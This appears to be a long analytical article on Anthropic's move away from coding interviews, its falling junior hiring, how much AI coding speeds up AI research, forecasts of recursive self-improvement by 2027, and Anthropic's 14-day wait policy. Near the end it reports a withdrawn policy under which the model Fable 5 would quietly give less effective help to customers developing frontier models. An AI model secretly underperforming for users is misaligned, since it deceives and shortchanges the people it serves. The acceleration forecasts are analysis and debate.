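Many headlines left out the second half of that sentence. The Spanish outlet Qué! titled its article *Anthropic deja de pedir programación en las entrevistas* (2026; "Anthropic stops asking for programming in interviews"), and its summary wrongly calls Rieseberg Anthropic's head of engineering. *Un responsable technique d'Anthropic déclare que l'entretien de programmation est mort*, on the French site Developpez.com, calls him the company's head of recruitment, probably a mistranslation of "hiring manager", which means a manager who recruits for their own team. It also says that Anthropic seemed about to abandon coding tests.

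The headline of IT之家's *编程面试已死* (2026) attributes the view to Anthropic, although the article quotes Rieseberg's qualification. The headline *Anthropic hiring manager says he stopped giving coding interviews* (Cawley, 2026) is more accurate.

In its general guidance, Anthropic asks applicants not to use Claude in live interviews or take-home tests unless told otherwise, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026). TechSpot concludes that people applying to other teams will probably still face a coding round. This is reasonable, but the guidance doesn't show how many teams have one.

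### What the exercises measure

In a typical coding interview, a candidate has less than an hour to solve a small programming problem while an interviewer watches. The problem might be to find the first repeated word in a long document without comparing every word with every other. The candidate has to ask what counts as a repeat, choose a method, write the program and test it on awkward cases such as an empty document.

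Few engineers do coding interview exercises at work. Software Engineering Daily's *The Technical Interview Is Broken* (2026) describes the interview as a proxy for job performance and notes that an AI model can now solve any classic algorithm question on the first try.

That creates two problems, the first of which is cheating. Built In's *Is Anthropic’s ‘Cheating’ Scandal the End of the Coding Interview?* points out that a junior developer with an AI model can produce expert-looking code without understanding the system it belongs to. Employers can largely prevent cheating by supervising the test.

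Rieseberg's problem is that the job has changed, and supervision doesn't solve that. He considered small coding challenges a "weak but useful predictor" of success on his teams until Claude became better at them. He now sees no more point in an exercise in React, a library for building web pages, than in a quiz on assembly, a low-level language that few programmers still write by hand.

Rieseberg's evidence for this is thin. He writes that his most effective people succeed regardless of how good they are at such tests. But most of them presumably passed one to get the job, so he can't tell how people who failed would have done. Even if Claude is good at an exercise, the exercise can still show whether a person reasons carefully.

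### Three versions of one test

Claude had already caught up with the take-home test that Anthropic's performance engineers, who make programs run faster, give to applicants. Candidates do the test alone in their own editor. Anthropic preferred this to a live interview because an engineer has to understand a program before speeding it up, and may have to build debugging tools first, and both are hard to assess in 50 minutes. Candidates originally had four hours, which Anthropic later cut to two.

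The team's lead, Tristan Hume, described the test's redesigns in January 2026. According to TechSpot, Claude Opus 4 outscored most applicants within the time limit, so Hume made the test harder. Opus 4.5, released about six months after Opus 4, then matched the strongest candidates. Hume's third version uses unusual problems, similar to puzzle games, that Opus 4.5 could not solve.

The third version loses some of the realism that was an advantage of the take-home format, because few engineers solve such puzzles at work. Anthropic has since released several models stronger than Opus 4.5, so Claude may have caught up again.

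### Possible replacements

Rieseberg has not settled on a replacement. For now he looks through résumés and portfolios for small prototypes that show taste, empathy and principled thinking. Unlike a set exercise, a prototype shows what an applicant chose to build, but an interviewer would have to ask about it in detail to learn which choices were the applicant's and which were Claude's.

Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, replied to Rieseberg that she would rather watch candidates work with coding agents, because she learns more about their coding skills that way. In *A proposal*, the software blogger Seldo (2026) gives two examples of companies that have already changed their interviews. In 2025 the design software company Canva replaced its round on computer science fundamentals with one that requires candidates to use AI. Meta replaced one of its two on-site coding rounds.

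Seldo proposes giving junior candidates one AI model that plays a customer and another to build with, then seeing who works out what the customer needs. This resembles the work of an engineer who directs Claude, since people still make most of the planning decisions. But the simulated customer might give two candidates different answers, which would make their results harder to compare than scores on a fixed exercise.

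Most employers have been more cautious. Orosz (2025) reported in *The Pulse #146*, based on accounts from 63 engineers, that large technology companies were asking harder questions, while startups were dropping algorithm questions and take-home tests. Sophie Novati, who runs the interview-coaching company Formation, told the trade publication LeadDev that technical interviews were changing more slowly than she had expected. In an October 2026 ZipRecruiter survey of 1,500 employers, cited by TechSpot, 62.5% of those in the information sector required a formal skills test when people first applied. About 70% had moved such tests to supervised or in-person sessions to keep AI out.

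### The case for testing people without AI

Supervising Claude takes skills that engineers have mostly gained by writing and debugging code themselves. The programmer Beckett (2026) writes that people can't tell when a model is confidently wrong if their own confidence comes from a model. If candidates can use AI throughout an interview, the employer may not learn whether they can judge code without it.

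*Engineering interviews in the era of agents* describes how Elicit, another AI company, redesigned its interviews. Elicit's engineers spend most of their day directing teams of agents, but the company still wants to know whether a candidate understands the code.

This is a good argument for testing understanding, but a weaker one for the traditional exercises. Someone can be excellent at finding faults in a program and still struggle to invent an algorithm in front of an interviewer. An employer could measure the relevant skill more directly by giving candidates a few hundred lines of Claude's code with several planted bugs and asking whether they would merge it.

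### The fall in junior hiring

Anthropic has also changed whom it hires. In their October employment study, Wilmers and colleagues found that junior employees made up 14% of staff in technical departments, down from 21% in early 2025. The junior share of technical hires fell further, from 27% to 9%.

Anthropic tripled in size within a year, so it probably employs more junior engineers than before. If it had started with 1,000 people, with 61% of them technical and 21% of those junior, it would have had 128 junior engineers. At three times the size, with 56% technical staff and 14% of those junior, it would have 235.

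It is less clear whether Anthropic now hires fewer juniors each year. Their share of technical hires fell by two-thirds, so Anthropic would be hiring as many as before only if its technical hiring had tripled. The study, as quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), states only that technical hiring "has continued growing in absolute terms". Juniors' share of hires is still better evidence of a change in policy than their share of staff, which also falls when Anthropic promotes junior employees.

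The researchers analysed interview scorecards for thousands of employees since 2024. According to 腾讯科技, the share that mentioned skill with AI tools rose from about 5% to 15% for technical roles and from about 7% to 28% for other roles. Interviewers for technical roles also gave more weight to autonomy and judgment and less to specialist knowledge. One hiring manager expected models to remain better in some fields than in others, and wanted people who could move between fields as needed.

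About 85% of the technical assessments still didn't mention AI tools, which is surprising at a company where Claude writes nearly all the code. The guidance for applicants may explain this, because interviewers can't comment on how well a candidate uses Claude if the candidate isn't allowed to use it.

### How much of the fall is due to AI

The timing suggests that AI caused much of the 2026 decline in junior hiring. Job postings for juniors dropped especially sharply after December 2025, soon after Opus 4.5 was released. Core technical teams began discussing lower demand for juniors in January, and by April engineering and research teams were giving junior roles less priority. 腾讯科技 reports that the change was especially sharp for performance engineers, because Opus 4.5 had just caught up with applicants on their take-home test. One interviewee said that the team's needs had changed almost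 overnight.

The study also compared roles within the company and found that the number of junior employees grew more slowly in roles where staff used Claude for more complex work. This is useful evidence because Anthropic's rapid growth alone doesn't explain the difference. But those roles may also have needed more experience as the company grew, with or without Claude.

Managers' answers suggest a smaller effect. In April 2026, around a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI. Most managers said AI had led them to look for different skills. The survey could understate the effect on juniors, because a manager who hires a senior engineer instead of a junior one isn't hiring less.

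A company that triples in size in a year has reasons besides AI to prefer experienced engineers. Junior engineers need training, which is harder to provide when most of their colleagues are also new. Anthropic also became much better known over this period and was preparing to go public, so it could probably attract experienced engineers who would not have applied in early 2025. A manager with many such applicants might pass over a promising graduate even if AI had not changed the job.

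Other technology companies have also cut junior hiring. Startup Fortune's *Big Tech Quietly Stopped Hiring Junior Coders, and the Data Proves It* (2026) cites a report by the investment firm SignalFire, which found that hiring of new graduates and other entry-level staff at 12 large companies was about 65% lower than in 2019. Seldo cites Stanford research showing that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen nearly 20% since late 2022. Both comparisons start before coding agents were widely used. The technology news site Dataconomy reported that SignalFire's previous study, from 2025, attributed much of the decline to the end of low interest rates, after companies had hired too many people between 2020 and 2022.

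Anthropic was growing quickly, so tight budgets can't explain much about its junior hiring. But job cuts at other companies may have increased the number of experienced engineers looking for work, which would make it easier for Anthropic to avoid hiring beginners.

Seldo suggests that companies also avoid juniors because nobody knows how to interview them for the new kind of job. Without a test they trust, managers have to rely on an applicant's record, and a beginner has little or none. This may matter more in future, but it is unlikely to explain the fall in junior postings at Anthropic so far. The postings dropped about ten months before Rieseberg abandoned the coding interview, and he abandoned it only for his own team.

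Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) reports that outside researchers interviewed by the *Guardian* questioned the study's motives and framing so close to the stock-market listing. Anthropic benefits if other companies believe that Claude can do a junior engineer's work. Still, Wilmers and colleagues were frank about the limits of the company's efforts to help its workers. They wrote that none of its measures (giving employees shares, tracking which jobs are at risk and moving people into new roles) "directly address the slowdown in junior hires".

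### Experience or initiative

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, explained the preference for experienced people in an interview with *Reason*, saying that "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". Experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, but Claude can now do much of that work. The Decoder covered the interview in *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. About one in eleven of Anthropic's technical hires in 2026 was still junior, so that headline is an exaggeration.

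Rieseberg also thinks Claude has made it cheap to carry out a plan, but he is much more hopeful for beginners. When building something was expensive, newcomers needed years to gain enough status for a company to risk money on their ideas. Now they can build a prototype over a weekend and show it to management. Rieseberg has seen relatively new engineers overtake colleagues who are probably better coders. He gives the example of Anthony Morris and Alice Zhao, who built a working graphical interface for Claude Code in a weekend. The first public version came out about eight days later.

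Morris and Zhao were fairly new to Anthropic, but not necessarily to programming. Rieseberg writes that "junior" is the wrong word, and that his advice is for engineers without status or power. He is more likely to remember the weekend projects that became products than the ones that didn't. Most of his advice is for people who already have a job, because an outsider can't easily find out what a company's managers are trying to achieve.

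Junior engineers who do get a job may learn less from their colleagues than they used to. In Anthropic's 2025 staff study, employees said they now took questions to Claude first, and one had noticed junior people asking for help less often. Beckett thinks senior engineers will have to make a deliberate effort to mentor junior ones.

Clark and Rieseberg may both be right, but about different kinds of work. A bad prototype wastes a weekend, and colleagues who try it soon find out whether it is useful, so a beginner can fail several times without losing much. A large training experiment that fails can waste far more, so a researcher who can predict the failure is very valuable. Anthropic's hiring figures so far fit Clark's view better.

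## What automated coding does to the speed of AI research

Although Claude writes over 90% of Anthropic's new code, METR estimated in November 2026 that the company was improving its models at only about twice its earlier pace. Coding is only part of AI research, and the rest of the work limits the gain from faster coding.

### Amdahl's law

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl described this kind of limit in 1967, when engineers hoped to speed up programs by running parts of them on many processors at once. If a share p of a job runs s times as fast and the rest runs at its old speed, then:

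speed-up of the whole job = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If 90% of coding became ten times as fast, coding that used to take 100 hours would take 19, with 9 hours for the faster part and 10 for the rest. Coding as a whole would be about 5.3 times as fast. If coding was half of research work, 200 hours of research would take 119 hours, because the 100 hours of other work would not speed up. Research would be only about 1.7 times as fast.

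| Coding as a share of research time | Part of coding that speeds up | Speed of that part | Speed of other work | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 10 times | unchanged | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 99% | 10 times | unchanged | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 100% | instant | unchanged | 2 times |
| 30% | 90% | 10 times | unchanged | 1.3 times |
| 80% | 90% | 10 times | unchanged | 2.8 times |
| 50% | 90% | 10 times | 2 times | 2.9 times |

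Once Claude does most of the coding, further gains in coding add little to the speed of AI research. Doubling the speed of all the other research work would help more than making all coding instant.

The 90% in this calculation is a share of coding time, but Anthropic's figure is a share of code. If engineers still write the hardest 10% of the code themselves, and that part used to take 40% of their coding time, only the work that took the other 60% speeds up. Coding is then about 2.2 times as fast, and research about 1.4 times.

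Amdahl's law also assumes that people do the same mix of work as before. Economists often use a Cobb-Douglas function instead, which lets people do more of whatever has become easier. If code and other work matter equally, research output is proportional to the square root of the product of their amounts. Eight times as much code would then give 2.8 times as much research, and 45 times as much would give 6.7 times. Allowing for AI's longer code lowers these results to about 2.1 and 5. All four results assume that the extra code is as useful as the old code, and the 6.7 and 5 also depend on the 45-fold figure, whose unit is uncertain.

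### Computing power, experiment time and attention

Researchers spend some of their time waiting for computers. Suppose a researcher takes two days to write an experiment, waits five days for a model to train and spends a day on the results. If Claude cuts the writing to two hours, the cycle falls from eight days to a little over six, making it only about 1.3 times as fast. The researcher could run several experiments at once, but each one needs its own chips.

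*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI analysis, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that spending went to serving customers, so the total doesn't show how much more computing power researchers got.

Claude's coding can help ease the shortage of computing power. In a video that Anthropic showed to investors before the share sale, partly transcribed by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), co-founder Tom Brown says that adopting a new type of chip used to take dozens of engineers several months. In 2026, Mythos got Claude running on AMD chips in three days. It wrote or converted almost all the kernels, the low-level programs that do a model's calculations on a chip. A company that can use more types of chip can buy more computing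 power. But getting a model to run is easier than getting it to run reliably. The new Messages API, for example, took months to prepare for customers.

Human attention is the other limit, because people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. Claude can do some of the checking. Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Research results also need checking, and an experiment with a subtle flaw can pass every software test.

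### Experiments that became worth running

Faster coding also changes which experiments people run. A researcher with ten ideas, each of which takes two days to program, may try only the best two. If Claude can program each one in ten minutes, the researcher can try all ten. Amdahl's law doesn't capture this benefit because it covers only the time saved on work that people would have done anyway. Each extra experiment adds less, since the tenth idea is usually less promising than the first. The benefit is largest for small experiments that need few chips.

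Anthropic thinks such experiments matter a great deal. It argues that fundamental ideas, such as the Transformer design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is good at that kind of work. By this argument, research would keep accelerating even if Claude never became good at choosing problems, because people could spend most of their time choosing them. This is convincing for experiments that take minutes, but computing power still limits how many ideas anyone can test in large training runs.

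### What studies of developers measured

Controlled studies have measured the effect of AI on coding more directly than its effect on research. METR's early-2025 trial found that AI slowed developers down, but that result is out of date because the models were much weaker than today's. A more recent study, which was not randomised, found a 24% rise in merged pull requests at Microsoft. If coding takes up half of research time and becomes 24% faster, then by Amdahl's law research becomes 11% faster.

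Anthropic's engineers use agents much more heavily than the people in either study, so 11% is probably far too low for them. A randomised trial at Anthropic would be better evidence, but it would require some engineers to work without Claude for weeks, and few managers would agree to that.

### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

METR compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025. It mainly measured how fast Anthropic's best score rose on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number per model. METR estimated that progress had become 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Allowing for other uncertainties, METR would not have been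 surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. METR said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

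Anthropic's progress may have sped up for good or only jumped once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that the scores of released models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, with the pace otherwise unchanged. Unreleased models, which outsiders can't test, make that explanation harder to defend, and including recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

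The benchmarks mostly consist of tasks with clear answers, which suit coding agents best, so progress on less clearly defined work may have been slower. Anthropic said it had redacted METR's other evidence to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence, but METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

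According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in the public version of its August risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That version did not disclose how close to two the estimate was. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

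### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgment very uncertain. It thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. New training methods, for example, can have a large effect. Epoch AI analyzed four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The acceleration apparently came from reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The first reasoning models came out during METR's earlier comparison period, so their arrival alone can't easily explain a faster pace after October 2025.

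In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out what METR's result implies about researchers. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on what Anthropic calls compute multipliers, improvements that give the same result with less computing power. With a fourfold multiplier, a model that used to need 100 units of computing power to train needs only 25.

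Suppose computing power and multipliers each used to add one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four without buying chips any faster, researchers would have to get three units a year from multipliers, three times as many as before. If multipliers had instead added two of every three units, doubling the total to six would require five units from them, 2.5 times as many as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about METR's estimate.

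Researchers find multipliers by having ideas and testing them on computers. If labour and experiments matter equally, and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, finding multipliers about two to three times as fast requires speeding up labour by the square of that, or about four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the required speed-up. Cotra therefore concludes that AI may need to be speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, although the figure could be much higher or lower.

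Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, but surveys of this kind are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey showed little about the level of risk, because of the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. Redwood Research's essay on Anthropic's March poll of researchers, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, recommends that a third party survey the staff instead.

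A tenfold speed-up is also hard to reconcile with Amdahl's law. For research to go ten times as fast, at most 10% of the work could still run at its old speed, even if Claude did the rest instantly. Automating coding alone can't achieve this. Either Claude has also greatly sped up the design and analysis of experiments, or researchers are less than ten times as fast and something else has contributed to the acceleration.

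Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, suggests that computing power for experiments made up the difference. A company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to give them more chips, because their ideas are worthless until somebody tests them. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D computing power^0.45

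Researchers would have to work about 5.3 times as fast to make software progress 2.5 times as fast through labour alone. If their computing power rose in step with their speed, they would only have to work 2.5 times as fast. Labour would then account for 55% of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI, which would lower AI's share from 80% to 44%. This is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share falls below half.

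METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but the computing power for a final training run is separate from what researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli's explanation is plausible, and it makes METR's result much easier to reconcile with what is known about coding. However, it depends on Anthropic having given researchers more chips as Claude sped them up. Anthropic could test this by publishing its R&D computing power for each quarter since 2024. In September, it published how it divided that computing power in a single week.

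If Tadepalli is right, AI may still have caused the acceleration indirectly, since faster researchers were the reason to buy more chips. In that case, a government could slow research by limiting computing power for experiments, even if it could not stop researchers from using AI.

### Forecasts of AI replacing researchers in 2027

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has forecast automation partly from the speed of coding. In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up software engineers at the leading companies. They subtracted 1, since a speed-up of 1 means no change in speed, and estimated how fast the remainder was doubling. For example, three doublings of the remainder would take a speed-up of 1.5 to 5. They extended the trend to the point where a company would rather fire its human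 software engineers than give up AI for coding. Their forecasts had hardly changed since the previous update.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts a great deal because of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they used its estimates to calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They all now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development substantially. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers with no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

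| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's measurements of research automation | late 2027 |
| Run the group's full model on METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The full model gives the earliest date because it assumes that improvements in AI will speed up research further. The date is later if the model must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026.

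The methods agree fairly well, but they rely heavily on evidence from one company. If Anthropic's progress jumped once instead of accelerating, at least two of the four forecasts would be too early. The measurements of research automation cover only a few months of 2026, when the share of work that Claude led reached 26%. Extending such a short trend by more than a year is risky. The authors published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and they warned of possible modelling errors. They could not confidently explain why their August model had been so wrong.

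Cotra reaches a similar conclusion by simple extrapolation. If each improvement in AI speeds up the work on the next, superintelligence could arrive within a year.

### Reasons to expect a longer wait

The researcher Ege Erdil expects full automation much later, with a median estimate of 2040. That date is not directly comparable with the 2027 one, because full automation may include physical work, which a superhuman AI researcher would not have to do. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil still gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself beyond any human expert before 2029.

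*RSI Is the New AGI* quotes another sceptic, Matthew Barnett, who co-founded the company Mechanize with Erdil, as saying that "data and compute bottlenecks" stand in the way of recursive self-improvement. Arun Rao of the University of California, Los Angeles, says in the same article that he expects self-improvement to take longer to achieve than Anthropic does. Other observers cited there stress the gap between agents that carry out engineers' requests and agents that manage the whole process.

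Much of the disagreement is about whether plentiful AI labour can make up for scarce experiments. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating over the next year. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so sceptics can't check it. Anthropic also acknowledged in June that limited chip production, electricity or research judgment could stall the trend, but thought this unlikely because none of the capabilities it measured had levelled off. That is weak evidence, because growth can look exponential until it levels off.

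*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that there is not enough evidence to forecast automated AI research, and that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. It notes that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release. METR's assessment supports the shorter forecasts, but it covers one year of progress on tasks that are easy to score. The 2027 dates can only be right if AI also becomes good at research decisions that are much harder to score.

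### Recursive self-improvement in the S-1

Anthropic wrote in its filing that it "may imminently meet" a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The statement appears to come from the amendment of 2 November, since Cotra, writing on 6 November, dated it to that week. The threshold is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing the risks of more capable models. It requires that progress be at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that the increase be plausibly due to AI rather than to computing power or other inputs.

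Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold of two. That is a reasonable reading of METR's central estimate, but it is a close call. If only the acceleration caused by AI counts, Lifland and colleagues' figure of 1.7 falls short. If Tadepalli is right about computing power, AI's direct contribution is even smaller.

Recursive self-improvement is also the core of the filing's business plan, as Mowshowitz reads it. In the video for investors, Brown said that Claude "will be able to discover compute multipliers entirely by itself", so that their number would grow faster and faster, but he gave no date. His prediction goes further than the evidence on current models supports. Claude Fable 5 found no useful training method in Epoch AI's test, although Anthropic has released stronger models since.

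### The 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. He described this as an experiment. He also delayed the initial training of the company's next model by at least six weeks. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators unilaterally but would slow development only if the whole industry did.

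Fourteen days is enough time for some testing, since it includes ten working days, as long as METR had for its own tests of Mythos 5.1. Waiting that long would not slow research much. If a new model makes research 20% faster than the old one does, researchers who keep using the old model for two weeks lose less than three days. Even if the new model doubled their speed, they would lose only a week. The effect also depends on how Anthropic defines capabilities research, because a faster training program helps safety researchers too.

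Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that even the longer training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland and colleagues had called in November for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

In June, in posts that Willison quotes, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard had proposed a much stricter rule that would bar the company with the best model from using it for frontier AI research at all, while letting everyone else do so. Howard doesn't want to slow AI research, but he argues that a company that does should accept this limit. His posts followed Anthropic's announcement that Fable 5 would quietly give less effective help to customers developing frontier models, while Anthropic's own researchers used its best model for the same purpose.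 Anthropic withdrew the policy after widespread protests from researchers.

Howard's rule would keep the leading model from speeding up work on its successor, but it would also require the leading company to help its competitors catch up, which a company has little reason to do voluntarily. Amodei's proposed legislation would bind every frontier company. Among other things, it would require them to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. On the same assumption of a 20% faster model, a 90-day wait would delay a company by about 15 days.
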